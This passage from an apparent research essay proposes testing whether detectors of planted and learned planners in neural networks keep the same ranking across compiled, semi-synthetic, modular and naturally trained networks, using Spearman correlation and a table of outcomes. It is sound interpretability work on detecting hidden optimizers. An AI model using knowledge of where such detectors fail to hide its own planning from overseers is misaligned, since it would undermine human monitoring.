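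An experimenter could make a planted optimizer more like a trained one by starting with a clean planner and removing one simplification at a time. The corridor planner could first go through interchange training, which would give it more natural weights. The next version could share its components with an unrelated task, as in the networks with shared MLPs. Another could have a late stage that, in some corridors, steps right regardless of the plan, imitating a heuristic that overrides a search. If a detector stopped working at one of these steps, the experimenter would learn which simplification it had relied on. These versions would still lack any complication that nobody thought to include.

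### Ranking the same detectors on different planners

Running the same detectors on compiled, semi-synthetic, modular and naturally trained planners could settle part of the dispute. Scores would probably fall as the networks became more realistic, as ACDC's already tend to do between compiled and semi-synthetic ones. The experimenter should check whether the detectors keep the same ranking, because if they do, the best detector on compiled networks is still the best on the others, even if every score falls.

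Spearman's rank correlation measures this. For n detectors it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between detector i's ranks in two families of networks. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Suppose there are five detectors, and the first two swap places between compiled and naturally trained planners, as do the last two. The sum of squared differences is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. That sounds high, but 8 of the 120 possible orders would agree at least this well, so it would happen by chance about 7% of the time. With ten detectors, a correlation of 0.8 would have less than a 1% chance of being luck. The ten would have to be really different, since several versions of one probe are likely to rise and fall together.

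The experimenter would also need to know how much the ranking of detectors varies within a family. To measure this, they could split the compiled planners into two random halves and rank the detectors on each. If the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 with the ranking from another family is no evidence that the order really changes between families.

Every family should use the same task, perhaps small mazes, and the same scoring rule. Otherwise the ranking of methods could change for reasons unrelated to how the planner arose. Existing benchmarks don't meet this condition. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues comes close, but it uses one measure for its network with a known circuit and another for ordinary language models, so a change in the ranking might only reflect the different measure.

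The naturally trained planners are the main difficulty. The Sokoban networks are the best candidates, but they lack suitable negative controls, and detectors that use the same techniques used to produce the answer key could have an unfair advantage. For this family, the experimenter could use each detector to predict how the network will behave after a new edit, then score the prediction against the actual behavior. The other families would need the same test. This test would rank detectors by how well they locate the planner and its target, but not by how well they distinguish planners from other networks.

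Nobody appears to have run this experiment. If both sides agreed on the rules in advance, each would have something to concede.

| Result | What defenders of planted networks would have to accept | What critics would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| The order holds in all four families | Scores on compiled planners still aren't error rates for trained ones | Compiled planners are good enough for choosing between detectors of this kind |
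| The order changes between compiled and semi-synthetic planners, then holds | Compiled planners can't rank detectors | Planted networks can do so if their weights are natural enough |
| The order changes only for naturally trained planners | Natural weights are not enough, and the benchmark needs reverse-engineered networks | Unnatural weights were not the main problem |
| A detector fails on compiled planners but works on naturally trained ones | Failing on a clean optimizer does not disqualify a detector | One such detector doesn't show that the others' failures are harmless |

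Even the first result would cover only small planners, and critics could reasonably withhold judgement about language models that search in their written reasoning. The ranking of detectors seems likely to change somewhat. *The Model Organism Lottery* ranked training methods by how readable the resulting models were, and the ranking often changed with the planted behaviour, the tool or the underlying model. The paper didn't rank detectors, but its results suggest that a ranking found in one kind of planted network may not hold in another.
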